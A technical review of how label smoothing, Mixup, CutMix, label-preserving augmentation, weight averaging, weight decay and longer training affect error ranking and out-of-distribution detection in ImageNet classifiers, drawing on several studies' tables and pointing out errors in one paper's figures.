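Xia and colleagues tested how label smoothing affects selective classification. They trained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet, varying only the smoothing strength and using only random crops and flips for augmentation. They then ranked 40,000 validation images by MSP.

When the networks answered on every image, smoothing slightly reduced the error rate. As they answered on fewer images, the smoothed networks soon had higher error rates than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing made them worse. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted images, all the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image. Other scores computed from the softmax probabilities, such as entropy, behaved like MSP. The energy score was much worse than MSP at finding errors even without smoothing, and smoothing made it worse still.

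A second test added 50,889 sketches of the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet-Sketch. The sketches look very different from the training photographs, but each has a correct label, so they are not OOD in the sense used here. The table shows what ResNet-50 accepted when it kept the 10% of images with the highest MSP.

| Smoothing strength | Photographs accepted | Errors | Sketches accepted | Errors | Overall error rate |
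|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 | 10.0% |

At the V2 strength of 0.1, the number of accepted errors nearly tripled, and most of the additional errors were sketches. The transformer's accepted errors rose less steeply, from 125 without smoothing to 260 at 0.1 and 548 at 0.3. Part of the rise in accepted sketches is harmless, since ResNet-50 also accepted more sketches that it labelled correctly (1,370 instead of 1,074 at strength 0.1).

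Smoothing also made error ranking worse outside ImageNet, in street-scene segmentation, CIFAR-100, movie reviews and two small tables of customer data. The effect was smallest on the customer data. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because simple data leave fewer badly fitted examples for smoothing to treat unequally.

Label smoothing may explain why earlier benchmarks found that the confidence scores of several accurate public models were surprisingly poor at separating correct predictions from errors. Many of these models, including Swin and ConvNeXt, had smoothing in their training code. But such models often use Mixup as well, so the public checkpoints can't show how much of the problem comes from smoothing. In the controlled networks, logit normalisation, which rescales each image's logits after training, recovered most of the separation lost with smoothing.

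### From wrong predictions to unknown images

The same argument does not necessarily apply to OOD images. If it did, smoothing would lower the logits of familiar images but not those of unknown ones. An OOD image belongs to none of the training classes, so $q$ is 0 for any class the network predicts, and the formula would give an extra gradient of −0.0001.

The formula describes the gradient on a training image, so it doesn't determine whether the logits of OOD images fall by more or less than those of familiar images. The network never trains on OOD images. Their logits change only because they pass through the same weights, and the change depends on how much their features overlap with those of the training images.

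How well a score finds errors doesn't show how well it detects OOD images. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM detected OOD images well but was useless for finding errors. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two abilities were negatively correlated. Methods that detected OOD images well could squeeze the scores of familiar images together, making errors harder to find.

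The sketch results are more relevant to OOD detection, because smoothed networks become relatively more confident on these images, which are unlike the training set. But many sketches have features of their class, such as a dog's outline, that an OOD image may lack. Xia and colleagues leave the effect on OOD detection for later work.

### When smaller logits change the order

Xiong and colleagues address the question for the MLS in two propositions and a measurement.

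According to Proposition 4.1, the largest logit rises less, or falls more, in one training step with smoothing than without it, and the difference is proportional to $a(1 - 1/K)$. Xiong and colleagues prove this by tracing how a gradient step changes the last layer and the features, and how both changes affect the logit. They keep only the largest logit's own gradient, reasoning that it tends to be far larger than the others. They also assume that the predicted class is the true class. For a misclassified training image, this factor would be $-a/K$, the value that Xia and colleagues found, and the inequality would fail. Proposition 4.1 therefore explains why smoothing lowers the largest logit for correctly classified training images, but it does not cover OOD images.

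Proposition 4.2 gives a condition under which lower logits lead to worse detection. Let $s_i$ and $s_o$ be the largest logits of an ID and an OOD image before the change in training, and let $r_i$ and $r_o$ be the fractions by which they shrink. After the change, the ID image ranks at least as high if

$$(1-r_i)\,s_i \geq (1-r_o)\,s_o$$

If $r_i = r_o$, the two factors cancel and the order stays the same. If $r_i$ is larger, the ID image needs a bigger lead than before to rank above the OOD image. In that case, the AUROC cannot rise as long as ID logits are never negative and $r_i$ is below 1. The drop in AUROC grows with $(r_i - r_o)/(1 - r_o)$.

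Suppose an ID image has a largest logit of 15 and an OOD image has one of 12. If the ID logit shrinks by 40% and the OOD logit by 20%, they become 9 and 9.6, and the order reverses. If both had shrunk by 40%, they would be 9 and 7.2, and the order would not change. With the unequal shrinkage, the ID image keeps a larger logit only than OOD images that started below 11.25 (15 × 0.6 / 0.8).

Whether smoothing meets this condition has to be measured. On ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues compared the largest logits of networks trained with and without smoothing. Smoothing lowered the largest logit for both ID and OOD images, by a larger percentage for ID images. They show the decreases in a bar chart without exact figures. Random Erasing and TrivialAugment, which change the image but not its label, had little effect on the largest logit.

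This measurement carries most of the explanation, because neither proposition shows why OOD logits should shrink less.

AUROC also does not have to fall when smoothing shrinks the largest logits of ID images more, on average, than those of OOD images. Proposition 4.2 treats $r_i$ and $r_o$ as constants, and its extension to varying shrinkage requires the largest logit of every ID image to shrink by a larger fraction than that of every OOD image. Suppose two ID images have largest logits of 20 and 10, and an OOD image has one of 11. If these become 12, 10 and 9.9, the ID logits have fallen by 20% on average and the OOD logit by only 10%, yet AUROC has risen from 50% to 100%. The propositions explain how smoothing can damage the ranking, but an OOD test is needed to establish that it does.

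### Experiments that change only the smoothing

The first such tests used small images. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They varied the smoothing strength and tested each network on several other image collections. OOD detection got worse at every strength, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. The strength with the lowest ECE improved accuracy but worsened OOD detection. Above that strength, AUROC dropped sharply for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

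Lee and Cheon explain the damage by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that fine-tunes a classifier on OOD images and trains it to give them equal probabilities for all classes. Smoothing adds the same term to the loss but applies it to ID images, so the network learns to treat them a little as if they were OOD. The comparison makes the direction of the effect plausible but, like the gradient argument, doesn't determine how real OOD images score.

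Their other experiment shows that soft labels are not harmful in themselves. They improved a network's OOD detection with outlier exposure, then used its probabilities as soft labels for a second network, which saw only ID images. The second network detected OOD images about as well as the first. With handwritten digits as the OOD images, the AUROC rose from 84.3% to 91.0%. The damage from smoothing therefore seems to depend on the probabilities assigned to the wrong classes, which smoothing makes equal.

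The best evidence for ImageNet comes from Xiong and colleagues, who used the simple recipe to train ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 for 100 epochs, both without label smoothing and with it at strength 0.1. They averaged the results of three training runs for each version.

| Score and OOD group | AUROC without smoothing | AUROC with smoothing | FPR95 without | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS, near-OOD | 82.90% | 80.74% | 59.76% | 67.81% |
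| MLS, far-OOD | 91.11% | 87.25% | 34.03% | 47.82% |
| KNN, near-OOD | 81.59% | 81.37% | 58.26% | 58.46% |
| KNN, far-OOD | 91.49% | 91.14% | 31.15% | 31.49% |

Smoothing raised accuracy from 86.37% to 86.87% but lowered AUROC with the MLS by about two points on near-OOD data and four on far-OOD data. AUROC with the KNN score fell only slightly, but even a small loss fits poorly with *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which reports that smoothing improves nearest-neighbour detection.

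In two tables, Xiong and colleagues list the MLS results for label smoothing under mixup. Four other tables list the same results under label smoothing, so the mixup label is almost certainly a mistake.

Averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images, the loss differs a good deal between scores:

| Score | Without smoothing | With smoothing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 87.49% | 85.41% | −2.08 |
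| MLS | 87.01% | 84.00% | −3.01 |
| ViM | 86.98% | 83.31% | −3.67 |
| Energy | 86.68% | 82.15% | −4.53 |
| NNGuide | 87.83% | 71.48% | −16.35 |

NNGuide was the best of these scores without smoothing and by far the worst with it. It multiplies an image's energy score by a weighted average of the energy scores of its nearest training images, so smoothing affects both factors, which probably explains much of the drop. The energy score lost only 4.5 points from smoothing alone on this smaller network with 200 classes, compared with almost 30 between the V1 and V2 checkpoints of ResNet-50.

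How much label smoothing hurts MLS also varies between datasets. In the CIFAR experiments by Xiong and colleagues, smoothing lowered AUROC by about five points on CIFAR-10, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but by only about one point on CIFAR-100.

They varied the label smoothing strength on ImageNet-200 to see whether weaker smoothing would help. The first three columns below show their results for the MLS, and the last shows the logit gap that minimises the loss with 200 classes.

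| Smoothing strength | Average AUROC | Accuracy | Optimal logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.01% | 86.37% | none |
| 0.10 | 84.00% | 86.87% | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 84.54% | 86.45% | 6.4 |
| 0.50 | 84.72% | 86.51% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 81.30% | 75.30% | 2.4 |

Xiong and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that stronger label smoothing causes larger drops in AUROC. AUROC falls by three points at a smoothing strength of 0.1, recovers by 0.72 points up to 0.5, and drops further at 0.95. The recovery may be chance, since they report no spread between runs. The drop at 0.95 coincides with a loss of 11 points of accuracy, so a poorer classifier may be part of the cause.

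As smoothing strength increases from 0.1 to 0.5, the optimal gap shrinks by almost a third while AUROC barely changes. Smaller logits alone therefore seem to do little harm, as Proposition 4.2 would suggest. In the ImageNet experiments of Xia and colleagues, however, each increase in strength from 0.1 to 0.3 made error ranking worse. The two studies use different networks, datasets and scores, so the contrast is only suggestive.

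Nothing in the sweep suggests that reducing the label smoothing strength from 0.5 to 0.1 would protect OOD detection. The sweep did not include strengths between 0 and 0.1. On the small datasets, Lee and Cheon found that even weak smoothing harmed detection.

Xiong and colleagues tested label smoothing alone on ImageNet-200 but not on the full ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-200, smoothing alone lowered the average MLS AUROC by 3.0 points. Adding the other V2 ingredients, with training still at 100 epochs, increased the drop to 4.2 points, leaving an AUROC of 82.78%.

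## Mixup and CutMix

Mixup and CutMix combine two images into one training image and mix their labels in the same proportions. This softens the targets by amounts that vary between images, whereas label smoothing softens every target by the same amount. On ImageNet-200, light Mixup barely affects OOD detection, while CutMix harms it at least as much as label smoothing does.

### Making a blend

Both methods take two random training images, $x_A$ and $x_B$, with one-hot labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, and draw a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 as the share of the first image. They blend the labels in the same way:

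$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

Mixup applies these weights to every pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, x_A + (1-\lambda)\, x_B$$

CutMix uses a mask $M$, which is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 everywhere else:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so image B shows inside the rectangle and image A outside it. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) places the rectangle at random and makes it $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as wide and as high as the image, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the area.

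Suppose A is a photograph of a terrier, B is a photograph of a bus and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The target is 0.75 for the terrier class, 0.25 for the bus class and 0 for the other 998. Under Mixup, a pixel with brightness 200 in the terrier photograph and 40 in the bus photograph becomes 160, and the result looks like a double exposure. Under CutMix, a patch of 112 × 112 pixels from the bus photograph replaces a quarter of the 224 × 224 terrier photograph, and the rest stays unchanged.

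The cross-entropy loss on either blend is lowest when the terrier's logit exceeds the bus's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Mixing doesn't limit how far the logits of the other 998 classes can fall below these two, whereas label smoothing has an optimal gap for every wrong class.

Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and got an accuracy of 76.3% without mixing, 77.4% with Mixup and 78.6% with CutMix. Much of this kind of gain comes from the soft labels. On CIFAR-100, CutMix lowered a large network's error rate from 16.45% to 14.47%, but only to 15.89% when each blended image kept only the label of the source image that filled more of it.

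### How often images mix strongly

Training draws $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ puts most draws near 0 or 1, and a large one puts them near 0.5. *mixup* (2017) points out that the method becomes ordinary training as $\alpha$ approaches 0. The figures below follow from the distribution and apply to both methods.

| α | Average share of the smaller image | Blends with a smaller share below 1% | Blends with a smaller share above 25% |
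|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 42% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 19% | 29% |
| 1 | 25% | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 41% | 0% | 98% |

Mixup at its V2 setting ($\alpha = 0.2$) leaves more than 40% of training images practically clean. CutMix at its V2 setting ($\alpha = 1$) leaves hardly any clean, and the second image covers more than a quarter of the area in half of the training images.

### Why clean images get low confidence

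*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that Mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered images and labels, plus random perturbations that average to zero. Because the second image is chosen at random and ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, the smaller share of the target spreads evenly across all 1,000 classes over many blends. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that share averages 10%, so the average target is the same as under label smoothing at strength 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the share averages 25%, equivalent to a smoothing strength of 0.25.

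Training on blended images probably makes a network somewhat less confident on clean ones, because a faint second image can be hard to tell from ordinary clutter. In principle, a network that could infer the proportions of each blend could still give a clean image a probability near 100%.

An experiment by Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, supports this explanation. They blended images but gave each blend the hard label of the image with the larger share, and the effect on calibration disappeared. They also found that whether soft labels help depends on the mixing strength. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Mixup lowered the ECE from 2.3% to 1.9% with $\alpha = 0.4$ but raised it to 10% with $\alpha = 1$ because the network became underconfident. Accuracy was almost the same at both settings (96.2% and 96.0%). *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*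 (2021) reports an objection that Mixup does not necessarily improve calibration, because the blended inputs add uncertainty of their own.

The MixUp and CutMix ImageNet checkpoints in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues are badly calibrated, with ECEs of 20.4% and 18.8%, against 3.6% for the baseline. ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but if the MixUp network's error is all underconfidence, its average confidence is about 57% and its accuracy is 77.6%. The two checkpoints may well come from the CutMix paper by Yun and colleagues, which used $\alpha = 1$ for both methods, because their accuracies are within 0.2 points of those reported there. RegMixup, a variant that trains on clean images as well as blends, has an ECE of only 2.9%.

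### Separate effects on ImageNet-200

Xiong and colleagues added each method to the simple recipe and varied $\alpha$, again training ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. The AUROCs are for the MLS, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Training | α | Average AUROC | Change in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | | 87.01% | | 86.37% |
| Mixup | 0.2 | 86.48% | −0.53 | 87.11% |
| Mixup | 1 | 84.70% | −2.31 | 86.27% |
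| Mixup | 10 | 81.82% | −5.19 | 82.04% |
| CutMix | 0.2 | 83.93% | −3.08 | 86.68% |
| CutMix | 1 | 82.45% | −4.56 | 86.30% |
| CutMix | 10 | 81.58% | −5.43 | 85.89% |

Mixup at the V2 setting raised accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered AUROC by half a point, which could be chance. CutMix at the V2 setting lowered AUROC by 4.6 points and did not improve accuracy on this short schedule. It raised FPR95 from 59.8% to 73.6% on near-OOD images and from 34.0% to 54.5% on far-OOD images. The most extreme Mixup setting also lowered accuracy by more than four points, so a poorer classifier may explain part of its drop in AUROC. The same explanation does not apply to CutMix, because its accuracy hardly changed.

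Soft targets can't fully explain the loss of separation either. Mixup with $\alpha = 0.2$, CutMix with $\alpha = 0.2$ and label smoothing at 0.1 all have the same average target, yet they reduce separation by 0.5, 3.1 and 3.0 points, respectively. The large share of nearly clean images can't by itself explain Mixup's smaller loss, because CutMix at the same $\alpha$ has just as many. The two methods differ only in how they combine the pixels. CutMix may lose more because its patch can miss the object named in its label. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation* (Jeong, Cha and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of label noise in images made from patches of three or more images. Nobody has tested whether this noise causes the loss of separation.

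Randomly combining the two methods, as V2 does, caused a loss of 1.9 points, which is between the losses from Mixup and CutMix alone. With label smoothing added, the loss was 3.7 points, less than the sum of the separate losses (4.9).

The combination affected other scores as follows:

| Score | No mixing | Mixup or CutMix at random | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 86.54% | 85.58% | −0.96 |
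| GEN | 87.49% | 86.09% | −1.40 |
| MLS | 87.01% | 85.09% | −1.92 |
| ViM | 86.98% | 84.52% | −2.46 |
| Energy | 86.68% | 84.06% | −2.62 |
| NNGuide | 87.83% | 78.43% | −9.40 |

The scores rank in the same order as under label smoothing, with NNGuide again losing by far the most. KNN lost 0.4 points with Mixup alone and 1.4 with CutMix alone, so CutMix seems to damage the features somewhat as well.

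On the small datasets, Xiong and colleagues tested only the combination. With the MLS, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell by 3.5 points for near-OOD images and 7.0 for far-OOD images, several times the drop from label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 3.1 and 2.2 points. With KNN, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose by about one point for both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

#### An error in the published figures

Xiong and colleagues compare ordinary mixup with two repaired versions, RegMixup and their own AugRevise, but the row labelled mixup in that comparison contains their label-smoothing results. The correct mixup figures, an average AUROC of 85.09% and an accuracy of 86.86%, are in the supplement's table that lists each ingredient separately. The mislabelled row overstates both the loss from mixup and the gain from repairing it by 1.1 points.

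A second error is that the table on retraining the last layer swaps the CIFAR-10 rows for smoothing and mixing. This report uses the figures that two other tables agree on. The main paper also uses "mixup" to mean the random combination of Mixup and CutMix, so readers can easily blame Mixup for damage that comes mostly from CutMix.

### Blends that resemble unknown images

Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss. One extends their gradient argument from label smoothing to mixing. Using a first-order approximation of the Mixup loss, they write the extra gradient on the largest logit of a correctly classified image as

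$$\sum_{k \neq i^*} p_k \left(1 + p_{i^*} \log \frac{p_k}{p_{i^*}}\right)$$

where $i^*$ is the predicted class. They state that this is never negative, so that mixing always holds the largest logit down. But if the predicted class has a probability of 0.9 and a single other class has 0.1, the result is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 2.197), or about −0.1. For confident predictions, then, the formula gives the opposite of the effect it is meant to explain. The measured logits are better evidence. On ImageNet-200, mixing lowered the largest logit by a larger percentage for ID images than for OOD images, as label smoothing did.

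The other explanation is that blends act as artificial OOD images. A half-and-half blend of a terrier and a bus is not a normal picture of either, and its largest logit tends to be low, like that of an image of an unknown object. Training on blends might bring the logits of ID images closer to those of blends, and so closer to those of OOD images.

Xiong and colleagues examined this by blending test images and raising the share of the second image from 0 to 50%. For each share, they used the MLS to compute two AUROCs, one for clean ID images against blends and one for blends against OOD images. As the share grew, blends became easier to tell from clean images and harder to tell from OOD images. This shows that blends resemble OOD images in their largest logit, but images with equal largest logits can still have very different features.

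They also compared networks trained with and without mixing. Mixing lowered the AUROC of blends against OOD images at every share. They conclude from this that clean images and blends have become less separable, but the AUROC of clean images against blends is what measures that. At a share of zero, the "blends" are just clean images, so the lower AUROC there is the loss of OOD detection itself and can't explain it.

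The idea that less separation from blends causes less separation from OOD images is still an inference, which Xiong and colleagues call only likely. The best support comes from AugRevise, which adds a loss that keeps the largest logits of clean images above those of blends. It raised the average AUROC to 87.7%, slightly above training without mixing, but it also trains on clean images, which could account for part of the improvement.

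### Results on the full ImageNet

On ImageNet-1K, the evidence on mixing alone comes from Krumpl and colleagues' ResNet-50 checkpoints. The AUROC and FPR95 columns show averages over 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets. The last column shows results for MLS on iNaturalist only.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95, MLS on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% | 30.62% |
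| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 52.89% | 57.70% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 58.89% | 70.93% |

CutMix again hurts detection more than Mixup, this time in a larger network with five times as many classes. Mixup loses 4.9 points, far more than the half point it lost on ImageNet-200. If the checkpoint used $\alpha = 1$, the closer comparison is the 2.3-point loss at that setting. The remaining difference could come from the longer training, the larger number of classes, or the average over detectors, which includes several that depend on particular patterns in the features. One checkpoint per method is not enough to separate these explanations.

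Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline partly to narrower distributions of the largest logit, in which ID and OOD images overlap more. They also found that the MixUp and CutMix networks separate correctly classified and misclassified ID images from OOD images about equally well, whereas most of the other networks separate the correctly classified ones better. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a CIFAR-100 network trained with CutMix was poor at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

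### Earlier reports that mixing helps

Both 2019 papers concluded that mixing improves OOD detection, but they disagree about Mixup. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on STL-10, a small collection of images in ten classes. They used the top probability as the score and images from other ImageNet classes as the unknowns. Mixup with $\alpha = 0.4$ raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3%. With random noise as the unknowns instead, the AUROC rose from 73.3% to 95.9%.

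Yun and colleagues trained a much larger network on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over seven OOD sets, again with the MSP.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.3% | 73.7% |
| Mixup | 49.3% | 88.2% |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 68.7% | 81.2% |
| CutMix | 94.4% | 31.0% |

In this test, Mixup did no better than random ranking and CutMix did far better than ordinary training, whereas on ImageNet Mixup did better than CutMix. The Cutout result is also hard to reconcile with later work, because Random Erasing alters images in nearly the same way and changed the MLS results on ImageNet-200 by less than half a point.

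The choice of unknown images probably explains some of the disagreement. Both tests include noise images, which produced nearly all of the gain in the first. A network's response to noise is weak evidence of how it will respond to an unfamiliar animal. Both papers also used the MSP, whereas the ImageNet-200 results for mixing use the MLS and other scores, and a change in training can worsen detection with one score but not with another.

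The baselines also matter. The ordinary VGG-16's 73.3% on pure noise left much room for improvement. Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 baseline overfitted late in training: its validation error rose while the CutMix network's kept falling. An overfitted network may be too confident on everything, so almost any strong regularisation could look good by comparison. No experiment has changed the dataset, the score and the baseline one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the disagreement.

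Jeong and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to label with high confidence. The area under the precision-recall curve was 16.96% without mixing, 16.30% with Mixup and 15.85% with CutMix. Random ranking scores the share of OOD images in the test, which is 16.7% when ImageNet-O has its normal ratio of 2,000 OOD images to 10,000 ID images. If Jeong and colleagues used that ratio, all three networks were close to guessing, and the test was too hard for the small differences in score to show how much mixing reduces the separation between ID and OOD images.

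## Label-preserving augmentation, long schedules, weight averaging and weight decay

The other V2 ingredients distort the training images, lengthen training, average the network's weights and adjust its weight decay, without changing the labels. Each barely affects OOD detection with the MLS when added alone to the simple recipe on ImageNet-200, though weight averaging improves it on far-OOD images. The effect of longer training is less certain, because extra epochs seem to do more harm when the recipe also softens the labels.

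### Changing the image but keeping its label

V2 uses the first two of these methods, and other ImageNet checkpoints use the rest:

- TrivialAugment applies one random operation, such as a change in brightness, at a random strength.
- Random Erasing blanks out part of an image.
- RandAugment applies several random operations to each image, at a strength that the developer sets.
- AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search for combinations of operations that work well.
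- AugMix blends several distorted versions of the same image.
- PixMix blends an image with a synthetic picture, such as a fractal.

AugMix and PixMix mix pixels without combining two labelled photographs, so the original label still applies. A distorted photograph of a terrier keeps its one-hot target, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the terrier logit and the others grows.

Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) warn in *IPMix* that label-changing methods can cause "manifold intrusion", in which a blended image looks like a real image of one class but carries the label of another. Label-preserving methods avoid this conflict as long as the object stays recognisable.

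### One ingredient at a time

Xiong and colleagues tested five of these ingredients separately, again with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200. The results are for the MLS.

| Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recipe | 82.90% | 91.11% | 59.76% | 34.03% | 86.37% |
| Simple recipe, retrained | 82.43% | 90.84% | 60.21% | 34.40% | 86.40% |
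| TrivialAugment | 82.43% | 91.15% | 59.81% | 33.04% | 87.04% |
| Random Erasing | 82.57% | 90.94% | 60.40% | 34.52% | 86.54% |
| Weight averaging (EMA) | 82.74% | 92.83% | 59.12% | 27.71% | 86.40% |
| No weight decay on normalisation layers | 82.60% | 91.82% | 59.98% | 30.93% | 86.37% |
| 200 epochs instead of 100 | 83.00% | 91.04% | 59.94% | 33.74% | 87.01% |

The first row comes from networks that OpenOOD supplies, and the second from Xiong and colleagues' attempt to reproduce them. The two rows differ by 0.47 points of AUROC on near-OOD and 0.27 on far-OOD images, about as much as most ingredients differ from the first row. TrivialAugment lowers near-OOD AUROC by 0.47 points relative to one baseline and not at all relative to the other. These results rule out a loss as large as CutMix's 4.6 points, but they can't show whether TrivialAugment or Random Erasing has a small effect in either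 direction.

The effect of these ingredients also depends on the score. TrivialAugment and Random Erasing lowered KNN's far-OOD AUROC by just over a point each, from 91.49% to 90.43% and 90.31% respectively, while label smoothing lowered it by only a third of a point. Keeping the labels intact therefore protects the logits, but the features may still change. NNGuide also lost a little over a point with each augmentation, while GEN, ViM and the energy score lost less than half a point.

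TrivialAugment clearly improved OOD detection on small images. With the MLS, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network from 87.52% to 92.15% and cut FPR95 from 61% to 32%. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.9 points on near-OOD images and 3.2 on far-OOD images. These gains did not appear on ImageNet-200, so results on small images do not reliably predict how an augmentation will perform on ImageNet.

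A method's effect can also depend on which other methods it is combined with. When Xiong and colleagues added TrivialAugment and Random Erasing to a recipe that already had label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, AUROC fell by another 0.7 points on near-OOD images and 0.3 on far-OOD images, and accuracy did not improve. Huang and colleagues saw a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where Mixup and CutMix together reduced the error rate from 21.3% to 20.2%, but adding AugMix raised it to 23.4% and made calibration worse. They suggest that the combined distortions were too strong for the network to learn useful features.

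The single-ingredient tests leave out V2's smaller training crops and repeated augmentation, so the separate effects of those two are unknown.

### Augmentation on the full ImageNet

Many of the ResNet-50 checkpoints that Krumpl and colleagues collected were trained with label-preserving augmentation. The AUROC and FPR95 columns are averages over 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
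|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.63% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
| AutoAugment, 270 epochs | 77.52% | 89.54% | 40.22% |
| Baseline | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| RandAugment, 270 epochs | 77.65% | 88.78% | 43.16% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43% | 88.07% | 44.60% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18% | 87.29% | 46.45% |

AugMix and AutoAugment improved both accuracy and average separation, and RandAugment lost only 0.3 points of AUROC. The MixUp checkpoint has nearly the same accuracy (77.55%) as these three, but its average AUROC is 84.13%. A gain of one and a half points in accuracy therefore doesn't have to reduce separation.

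AugMix and AutoAugment outperform the baseline by too little to count as a reliable improvement, since there is only one checkpoint for each. Krumpl and colleagues report standard deviations of about ten points, but these describe the spread across detectors and test sets, not across training runs.

PixMix mixes fractals into training images but leaves the labels unchanged. It lowered AUROC by 1.0 point at 90 epochs and 1.8 at 180, compared with 4.9 for MixUp. This suggests that blended labels cause much of MixUp's loss, although the methods also differ in that MixUp mixes in other training photographs rather than fractals.

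### Weight averaging

During training, the weights jump around from step to step. An exponential moving average (EMA) smooths out these jumps by keeping a second copy of the weights and moving it slightly towards the current ones at each update:

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,\bar\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\bar\theta$ is the average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an averaged weight of 1.0 and a current weight of 2.0 give a new average of 1.1. The average mostly reflects the last $1/(1-\gamma)$ updates, which would be 50,000 at V2's listed value of 0.99998. PyTorch adjusts the decay internally so that the setting does not depend on the number of epochs.

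EMA produced the largest gain in the ImageNet-200 test. With the MLS, far-OOD AUROC rose by 1.7 points and FPR95 fell from 34.0% to 27.7%, well beyond the gap between the two baselines. With KNN, far-OOD AUROC rose by 0.7 points, but near-OOD AUROC fell by 1.1. Neither the training targets nor accuracy explains the gain, because EMA does not change the targets and did not noticeably raise accuracy.

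Another kind of weight averaging, called a model soup, combines several networks after training. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested soups of vision transformers that started from the same CLIP model, trained on image-caption pairs. The soups had no consistent advantage over the individual networks. They were among the better detectors with some scores but failed completely with KNN and ViM.

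### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero during training, in proportion to its size. V2 cuts its strength to a fifth and exempts the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

The strength of weight decay affects confidence. With one-hot targets, larger logits can keep lowering the training loss, and *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that a network can produce them by enlarging its weights. Weight decay limits this growth. In a 110-layer ResNet, Guo and colleagues found that less weight decay made calibration worse. Too much weight decay harmed accuracy but didn't seem to harm calibration.

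Worse calibration doesn't necessarily mean worse OOD ranking. Xiong and colleagues describe testing only the exemption of normalisation layers from weight decay. The exemption raised far-OOD AUROC by 0.7 points with the MLS, but with KNN it lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.4 points and raised near-OOD FPR95 from 58.3% to 62.6%. Their results don't show how V2's fivefold reduction in weight decay affects OOD detection in a convolutional network.

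### Longer training

Longer training gives a network more time to become overconfident, because one-hot targets keep rewarding higher confidence after accuracy has levelled off.

Suppose further training raises the probability a network gives the true class from 0.90 to 0.99 on every training image. The training loss drops from 0.105 to 0.010 per image. On new images, the network is right 90% of the time, and on the other 10% its probability for the true class falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Its average loss on new images rises from 0.33 to 0.47, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

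In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also discusses this training run. The test loss and error rate both dropped when the learning rate fell at epoch 250. The model then started to overfit to the loss, which even improved its accuracy.

Higher confidence alone does not necessarily change how MLS ranks images, so its effect on OOD detection has to be tested. The table compares shorter and longer training in four cases. The first two are Xiong and colleagues' MLS results on ImageNet-200, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images. The other two are Krumpl and colleagues' averages for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

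| Training | Epochs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recipe | 100 → 200 | 86.4% → 87.0% | 87.0% → 87.0% |
| Full V2 recipe | 100 → 200 | 86.7% → 88.1% | 82.8% → 82.0% |
| PixMix | 90 → 180 | 77.4% → 78.2% | 88.1% → 87.3% |
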